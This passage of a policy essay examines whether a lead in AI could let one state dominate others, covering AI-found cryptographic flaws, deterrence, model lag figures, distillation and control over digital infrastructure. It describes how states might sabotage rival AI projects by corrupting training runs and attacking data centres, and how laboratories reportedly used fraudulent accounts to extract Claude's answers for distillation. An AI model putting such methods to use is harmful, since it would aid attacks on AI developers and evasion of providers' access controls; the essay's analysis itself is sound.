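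The clearest example so far of what a lead in AI can give a government came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure that is easy to reverse with the right key and practically impossible to reverse without it. The weaknesses are shortcuts in the mathematics, which correcting code can't fix, so everyone using an affected procedure has to move to a different one. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected procedures, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

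For some period, then, Washington knew about flaws that most other governments presumably did not. An intelligence agency could use such flaws to read foreign messages if the attack was practical. There is no public evidence that any American agency did this. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no sudden collapse of encryption was coming. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. Outsiders therefore have little evidence beyond statements from parties who wanted to reassure the public.

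In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described methods for attacking two other procedures, but neither attack put any working system at risk. In December, one government was the first to learn of weaknesses that did affect the internet's defences. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a Chinese laboratory to tell Beijing first, although Ding notes in ChinAI that it is unclear whom those rules cover.

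The same episode shows how such an advantage can be lost. Two companies made the discovery separately, so a third could too, and they note in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The US standards agency NIST had already published a remedy, a set of "post-quantum" procedures that rest on different mathematics, and both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Countries and firms that take longer will stay exposed for longer, and a spy agency that has stored old encrypted messages may eventually be able to read them. That would seriously extend one state's surveillance, but it would not give that state control over another government.

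### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A leading state that wanted a strategic monopoly would have to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might help, such as sensors that locate submarines, systems that find mobile missile launchers, and defences that shoot down any missiles the attacked country still manages to fire. Amadori and colleagues quote the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

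Those defences would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose 100 warheads survive a surprise attack and the leader's defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the interceptions are independent, the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of losing at least one city. At 99.9% per warhead, that chance is still nearly 10%. The leader could not test its defences against a real attack beforehand, and a single software flaw could let many warheads through together. The United States spent heavily on a missile shield in the 1980s but, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, never came close to an impermeable one.

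Nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest much better than from economic pressure or cyberattacks. A government would be unlikely to launch them over a trade threat or a hacked ministry, since it would be inviting its own destruction. They also do little for the many countries that have none.

Rivals might also stop the leader before it got that far. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states should deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start by spying on a rival's AI developers. It could then secretly corrupt their training runs, attack the power and cooling systems of their data centres with malware, and finally bomb the buildings. Large data centres are hard to hide and can't currently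 be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think major powers are already in this situation, whether or not they realise it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, would stay stable. It requires rivals to be able to see and damage each other's projects. They can probably do both while training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security at the laboratories would also have to keep terrorists from stealing a model while remaining weak enough for foreign spies to get in. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing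 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would instead deter conflict by making AI systems and their suppliers more resilient. If the United States succeeded in this, China would find it harder to sabotage American projects, which would weaken MAIM.

Precedents are mixed on whether states would act. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm, however, did damage Iran's nuclear facilities. A nuclear test is also an unmistakable event, whereas AI improves with every release, so a government might never find a moment that clearly justified an attack. The American think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government prepare with an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general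 intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

Sabotage can make dominance harder even if it sometimes fails. A leading state that expected sabotage would have to spend time and money on protection, and the delay might erase a lead of only a few months. But a failed attempt could start the war it was meant to prevent.

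A state whose lead in AI frightens other countries gives them a reason to pool their chips, money and weapons, even if they dislike each other. The United States could instead lead with the support of its allies, since its alliances already contain much of the world's wealth and the key suppliers of chips. But it would need to keep those allies, and using its lead to force censorship on them would undermine the coalition that made the lead possible.

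### How quickly could a lead change an army?

All of this assumes that governments can put better AI to use before their rivals catch up. Anthropic's *2028* predicts that a regime could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding thinks this is far too fast. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies (inventions that many industries can use, such as electricity) and found that each took decades to spread through economies and armies.

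His main military example is electricity, which transformed armed forces gradually, and mostly through better communication, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. He argues that although drone swarms attract attention, AI's larger effects may come from duller work, such as moving supplies, and will arrive only after armies have reorganised. He adds that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies now develop and test some equipment that fast, though he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there.

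Ding's argument also weakens the case that China would benefit most if Chinese and American models were equally good. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the rate of American businesses, even though China has large suppliers such as Alibaba. If Chinese firms and agencies are slow to adopt AI too, matching American models would not be enough to put China ahead.

An obvious objection is that AI, unlike electricity, can help people install it. A factory owner in 1900 had to work out how to rearrange the machines, find electricians and retrain the staff. A capable AI system can write the software that connects it to an army's databases, train the users and suggest a better way to organise the work. If AI also improves itself, ten years of slow adoption might shrink to one or two. A reader of Ding's newsletter complained that, apart from one sentence, Ding dismissed this possibility.

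Ding concedes that self-improving AI could be different. He points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their jobs became designing its working environment and checking its output. Ding asks how long it would take an entire army to make similar changes. The question is fair, but the experiment is weak evidence that it would take decades, because the three engineers adapted quite quickly and better models should leave less to clean up.

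Militaries will probably adopt AI faster for some uses than for others. A hacking unit can switch to a new model in days, and the cryptographic discoveries went from unreleased models to the US government without any army having to reorganise. But building a million drones takes factories, and officers have to trust a targeting system before they will rely on it in battle. A lead of a few months would therefore be most useful for espionage and sabotage, and least useful for holding territory.

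### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has once before been the only country with a revolutionary weapon. No other country had an atomic bomb from August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. The United States also had by far the largest economy in the world, and the Soviet Union, its main rival, had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War.

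The United States got much less from its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, on terms that would have stopped the Soviet programme, and Moscow refused. Communists backed by Moscow took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, although it had no bomb and the Americans did. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it relied on an airlift to feed the city until the blockade ended the following May. The monopoly lasted only four years, partly because spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on the design that the first Soviet bomb copied.

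During those same years, the Soviet Union spread censorship and secret police across a large part of Europe. Its armies already occupied the countries, and local communists were ready to run them. For this purpose, soldiers and local collaborators were more useful than the most powerful weapon in the world. East Germany, which later built the Stasi, began as the Soviet occupation zone.

The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect guide to what a state leading in AI could do. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army was huge. The United States also chose not to exploit its advantage. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but the American government did not adopt the idea, and its voters had just been through a long war. A more ruthless government might have issued ultimatums. The monopoly therefore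 shows that a state with an enormous military lead may fail to control others, but not that every such state would fail.

The atomic bomb also did not help its owner invent new weapons, whereas superintelligent AI might. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with sole possession of it could be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The conquest was less one-sided than that comparison implies, because Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of local allies and after a smallpox epidemic. But an AI lead that kept producing new kinds of weapons would give a state a greater advantage than a few dozen atomic bombs.

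### Defeating a country and governing it

To censor a foreign population, a state has to govern it or find somebody who will. Destructive power isn't enough, since a state can't use an atomic bomb to find out who is publishing a banned newspaper. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months. The United States then spent nearly twenty years trying to build a government that could survive without American troops. Its forces had vastly better weapons and surveillance than the Taliban throughout, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

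Occupations can succeed, though, and some have included censorship. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the American occupation authorities censored its newspapers, books and films, partly to suppress criticism of the occupation, and read large numbers of private letters. They needed thousands of staff, most of them Japanese. They were dealing with one exhausted country and could rely on its government, which was still working and had agreed to obey.

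AI could replace most of those thousands of readers, but an occupier would still need police to make arrests. If a dominant state had to supply the police itself in dozens of countries at once, it would need an enormous force or robots that nobody has yet built.

The dominant state would need far fewer resources to give orders to local governments than to replace them. The results would then depend on what it ordered. A ruler who already censors the press would lose very little by banning a few more subjects to please a stronger country. An elected government that did the same would face opposition from courts, journalists and voters, so the dominant state would have to threaten it with something worse than losing the next election.

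## How quickly do AI capabilities spread from the leader to other countries?

A state can threaten other countries with superior AI only while they have nothing comparable, and so far followers have matched the leader's capabilities within months. In early December 2026, anyone could download a Chinese model roughly as good as the best one American companies were selling three months earlier. By then the American companies had something better, so the followers have remained behind, though not by much.

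### Counting the months

Those three months are the follower's lag, the time it takes to reach a level that the leader has already reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose makers don't release the weights. For each major open-weight release, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a combined set of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

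This lag is backward-looking, a distinction the blogger scaling01 makes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag would measure how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. On 3 December the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and nobody can know how long an open-weight model will take to match it.

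Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student with some level of ability, θ, and each task as a question with some difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

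p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability pulls ahead. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, which scored 800 on this scale against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so a gap of 460 points multiplies them by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

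Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI test results are often unlike the human exam results for which statisticians developed item response theory. For example, CAISI had results from 35 AI models, while an exam board might have results from thousands of students.

Some measurements cover hacking alone. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had earlier found a lag of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

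| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January |
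| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 93 days |

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates disagree partly because some compare open models with closed ones, while others compare countries. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies release them too. The best American one in Raschka's count, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through its own servers, so a comparison of open and closed models counts those Chinese models as closed.

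Estimates of the lag also depend on the period they cover, because the lag grows and shrinks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with a breakthrough and the others then work out how it did it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, gives approximate readings from Epoch AI's index. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, and then widened to about nine by November. An average since 2023 therefore includes the period when Chinese laboratories were furthest behind.

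The choice of tests can matter even more. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was two months behind, not eight. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on competition mathematics, with 97% against 100% on one contest. But on two tests that were not public, DeepSeek scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on converting software from one programming language to another, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. Developers can train a model on public tests, sometimes by accident, and its scores then exaggerate what it can do on unfamiliar work. CAISI works for a government that would like its own companies to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

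Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, was ahead of leading American models on one task and behind on others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, the British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When given 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Kimi never took full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi was 95 days behind.

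Measurement error also makes the lag uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, with a margin of error from about 141 to 147. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 141 in January 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 just over 147 that July. So the Chinese model may have been anywhere from five to ten months behind.

A lag of three to eight months fits most of this evidence. The lag is generally longer on tests of hacking and unfamiliar problems than on broad averages and public tests. The longer lag in hacking is a problem for countries worried about the leader's power, because a short lead is most useful for spying and sabotage.

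### How followers keep up with less computing power

Chinese laboratories stay this close despite a severe shortage of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

Knowledge spreads easily because companies publish research, engineers talk to each other, and people change jobs. Even when a company keeps its method secret, everyone else can see from a successful product that the method exists. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. Several laboratories copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power.

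But American companies can also learn from DeepSeek by reading its papers and examining its open-weight models, and they can outbid it for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Even a follower that knew exactly what to copy would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

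Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers more than leaders and can work with a fairly small set of answers. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 were enough to pass much of its ability to other models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, tends to copy some abilities better than others. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on difficult science questions. A distilled copy with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Copying answers also doesn't replace the long training by trial and error that teaches a model to finish complicated tasks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the frontier with several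 times less computing power, but not ten times less.

A rough sum shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the computing power behind the best models grows fivefold each year. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be

ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years

or about 17 months behind. If copying made its computing power go five times as far, only a twofold shortage would remain, and the lag would fall to about five months. The growth rate and the fivefold saving are assumptions, but the result is close to the lags that researchers have measured. It also lends some support to Anthropic's argument in *2028* that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both distillation and the evasion of chip controls.

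### The dispute over distillation

American companies say Chinese laboratories distil American models on an industrial scale, training their own models on the outputs. Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP's report lists more than 28.8 million exchanges for operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

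These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they cover different periods. Distillation is a standard technique that American companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. They object to other companies getting answers from their models under false identities, often through intermediaries that hide where a request comes from, and using those answers to build a competitor.

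It is hard to tell how much of China's progress depends on distillation. DeepSeek, the company with by far the smallest count, made the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May 2026. It may have copied other companies' models, needed fewer answers, or relied mostly on its own engineering. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, concedes that test scores can't distinguish copied abilities from those Chinese laboratories developed themselves.

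*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part, which rests on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The distinction would matter a great deal if the United States managed to stop China from drawing on American work, or slowed its own research for safety. A follower that mostly copies would slow down when the leader did, while one with strong research of its own could overtake the leader.

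### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Chinese companies also obtain American computing power. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American company Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believed smuggling was taking place (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

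A Chinese laboratory could also rent the chips without breaking American law, because export controls covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

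It is too early to tell how the rule will affect new models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each of its models is three months behind when released, and releases are six months apart, the lag grows to nine months just before the next release and averages six. With a year between releases, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. Other Chinese laboratories would release models in between, but many of them would face the same shortage. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months.

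China can't easily replace the foreign chips with its own. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which estimates that Huawei's chip output will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced chipmaking machines and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions.

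The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the foreign chips that Chinese laboratories use, so Huawei's share of production isn't China's share of the world's computing power. It also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design. The large American advantage in chips has so far produced only a modest lead in models, so Chinese laboratories' success at copying matters as much as the chips.

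### Why the lead could widen

Public test scores don't cover the models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came to light in tests of unreleased models. Withholding a model also protects it from distillation, because competitors without access can't collect its answers.

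AI may also be speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

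Faster progress makes each month of lag more valuable. Suppose that capability doubles every four months, measured by how long a person would need for the hardest jobs a model can finish. If the leader's model can do 16-hour jobs, a follower four months behind can do 8-hour jobs. If progress becomes twice as fast and the follower is still four months behind, it is two doublings behind and can do only 4-hour jobs. In general,

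leader's advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Advantage if capability doubles every 4 months | Advantage if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times |

If progress speeds up, a follower's lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. When the doubling time is four months, a follower one doubling behind has a lag of four months. If the doubling time falls to two months and the follower slips to one and a half doublings behind, its lag is only three months, although it is further behind in ability. Raschka's figure of 93 days is shorter than Epoch AI's older average of seven months, but that doesn't prove that China's models have moved closer to the leader's in ability.

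It is less clear whether the follower also speeds up. Chinese laboratories can use AI in their own research too, and Anthropic complains that some of them use American models for it. But they have fewer chips to run models and test ideas. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected this shortage to give American companies a larger advantage within a few years, and thought the gap in capabilities was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had suggested that the gap might already be widening.

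Measurements since then are inconclusive. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been, but the latest lag in hacking is at the upper end of the range AISI found in July. The lead could grow from several months to a year or two if the new chip rule works, distillation becomes harder and AI research keeps accelerating. If any of these doesn't happen, the followers may keep up much as they have so far.

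### Using a model, running it for millions and building one

A country can benefit from another country's AI without being able to make its own. Anyone with an internet connection can use a closed model if its maker allows it. Running an open-weight model often takes little hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. The largest models need more hardware. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up nearly all the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips.

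A state could run a large surveillance system with far fewer chips than it would need to compete with the leading AI companies. Reading the messages of 50 million people, as in the earlier cost estimate, would mean processing about 700,000 tokens a second. If a server with eight chips could read 10,000 tokens a second, the government would need about 70 servers, or 560 chips. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to have data centres with millions of chips, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars per data centre.

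Some hacking abilities have become cheap in the same way. On AISI's simulated company network, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's code, but users had not yet received the updates. A small government that could never train GLM-5.3 could use it to make such attacks.

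Building a frontier model takes a large supply of chips, specialised staff and money for many failed experiments. AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments rather than the final training run, so copying a finished model doesn't give a country the ability to make the next one. If both leading countries stopped sharing their best models, other countries would keep what they had already downloaded but would fall behind year by year.

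### Which other countries gain

France has its own model maker, Mistral. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as a Claude model from the previous October, but well below OpenAI's best model at the time. Britain has a smaller AI industry than the United States or China, but its government tests the strongest American models with their safeguards switched off, so it learns early what they can do. Countries that host data centres, including several in South-East Asia, have earned money from the demand for computing power, but the new American rule threatens some of that business.

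Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are in a stronger position than their own AI models alone would give them, because their companies supply technology that every advanced chip depends on. If the United States tried to keep AI to itself, it would need their cooperation.

Poorer countries gain mostly from open-weight models. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open-source models and to train thousands of AI practitioners in the developing world (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). A business or hospital can run such a model without sending its data abroad, although Chinese models may come with censorship built in. Open-weight models also help governments that want to watch their citizens, and neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw a model from a police force that has its own copy. The spread of AI therefore makes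 it harder for one state to dominate the others, but it also helps many governments repress their own people.

Other countries' access to the best AI models depends on decisions by the American and Chinese governments. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It relaxed the restriction on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In July, according to Reuters, Chinese regulators discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to limit foreign access to China's best models, including open-weight ones. Some companies also have a commercial reason to restrict open-weight models, because it is hard to charge for a model that customers can download and run themselves.

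So far, Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their best models. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro four months after the regulators' meeting. If Beijing did restrict such releases, China would remain about as far behind the leader as it is now, but countries that rely on Chinese models would have to use weaker open-weight ones, such as Amazon's, or pay for closed models that an American or Chinese company could cut off.

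## Does supplying another country's digital infrastructure give control over it?

A foreign supplier's power over a country that uses its AI technology depends on which part it supplies. AI services depend on a "stack" of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications, and people reach them through telecom networks. A company that can cut off a model can usually also read what people type into it, because the model runs on its own machines. Other suppliers may have much less power.

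### From the cable to the app

Huawei, which has about 30% of the world market for telecom equipment, sells mobile operators the base stations and routers that carry their traffic, and often helps to maintain them. An engineer with remote access for repairs could copy traffic, block it or shut the equipment down, and a software update could add a hidden way in. Staff at Geedge, a Chinese company that sells national firewalls, have managed clients' systems remotely. A supplier with such access could also filter websites using deep packet inspection, which examines traffic as it passes through the equipment and logs, slows or blocks it.

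Encryption hides the content of most messages from whoever runs the network, but not who connected to which service and when. A government can also make operators buy from several manufacturers, require local staff to approve every remote session, and inspect the software. Britain tried inspection from 2010, at a centre in Banbury where specialists supervised by British intelligence examined Huawei's code at the company's expense. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese spying. The specialists also could not confirm that British networks were running the code they had examined.

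Chips give their makers less control, because a chip keeps working after the sale. The maker can refuse to sell more, or stop providing software and repairs, and the buyer then falls behind over several years. A maker could in principle build in a hidden off switch. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its chips, and Nvidia denied having any. Buyers can protect themselves by stockpiling chips or finding a second supplier, but few companies make good chips.

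The company that operates a data centre has more control over it than the company that built it. The operator's staff hold the administrator accounts, so they can copy a customer's files or cut off its service. Customers can encrypt stored files with keys that only they hold. But an AI model normally can't process an encrypted question, so the server has to decrypt it first, and anyone with full control of the server can then read it. Some newer chips shield data from the operator, although customers then have to trust the chipmaker.

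Cloud companies sometimes cut customers off for political reasons. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake. India did not support the sanctions, but Microsoft suspended Nayara's services, including email, because of them. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record conversations, block topics and replace the model overnight. App makers can do much the same to their users, and a foreign government can sometimes make them do it without supplying any of the technology. In June 2020 the American video-calling company Zoom closed the accounts of activists in the United States and Hong Kong after Beijing objected to their online commemorations of the Tiananmen massacre. Beijing could pressure Zoom because the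 company had staff and customers in China. Zoom restored the accounts after a public outcry.

### Watching the hub and closing it

A supplier becomes much more useful to its government when many countries depend on it at once. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this dependence develops. Networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where others are already connected. In a simple model of this growth, a hub with 50 links is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a rival with five. Once everyone uses a hub, leaving is hard, because a bank or a user gains little from a rival service unless others move too.

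A government with legal power over a hub can collect information from its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Besides having the hub on its territory, the government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owners.

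The United States has used SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, both to monitor payments and to help cut off another country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, which was easier because SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia. In 2012, American and European pressure forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the sanctions a condition of any nuclear deal, so the cut-off gave the West bargaining power. But getting an agreement on that one subject required the United States and Europe to act together and impose other sanctions as well, and Iran continued to censor its press.

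In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that showed how much a state could learn from internet hubs. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, described the US advantage as "a home game for us". Under a programme called PRISM, the US government could compel American technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. In "upstream collection", telecom companies such as AT&T helped the NSA copy data in bulk from the cables and exchanges that carry internet traffic. The agency also tapped the links between Google's data centres without telling the company.

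The NSA disclosures are the best evidence that a dominant supplier's government can watch people all over the world. Foreign governments had not agreed to this, and American allies' objections did not stop it. Farrell and Newman point out that European countries spied too, but had fewer network hubs at home and relied heavily on intelligence that Washington chose to share. The disclosures led Google to encrypt the links between its data centres, and led the US government to place some limits on its own collection, mostly to protect Americans.

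Washington was far more reluctant to cut countries off from the internet. According to Farrell and Newman, it lacked the legal means to make internet companies do this, and successive administrations believed that an open internet was good for American business and for democracy. American officials did once ask Twitter to postpone maintenance, during the 2009 protests in Iran, so that protesters could keep using it.

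With AI, Washington has been more willing to deny access. Its controls on chip exports to China, in force since 2022, also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. When it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models in June 2026, allied countries lost access too. American officials used the chip controls to hold back Chinese AI, not to bargain over how Beijing treats its citizens. Chinese laboratories have still stayed within months of the leaders, so even strong control over a key technology can fail to keep a rival far behind.

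### Three ways to run the same chatbot

Suppose a small country's health ministry wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. It could pay for a model that runs in a foreign company's cloud, have a foreign company build a data centre in the capital, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The foreign supplier would have very different powers in each case, even if the model were identical.

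| What the foreign supplier can do | Model in a foreign cloud | Foreign-built data centre on local soil | Open-weight model on local machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read patients' questions | Yes | Yes, if it runs the centre or keeps remote access | No, unless other software sends them out |
| Cut the service | At once | At once if it runs the centre; otherwise slowly, by refusing parts and repairs | No, but it can withhold later models |
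| Change the model | At any time | Only if it controls the updates | Only if the ministry installs a new version |
| Filter the answers | Yes, with new rules whenever it likes | Only if it controls the software | Only through what it trained into the model, which the ministry can alter |

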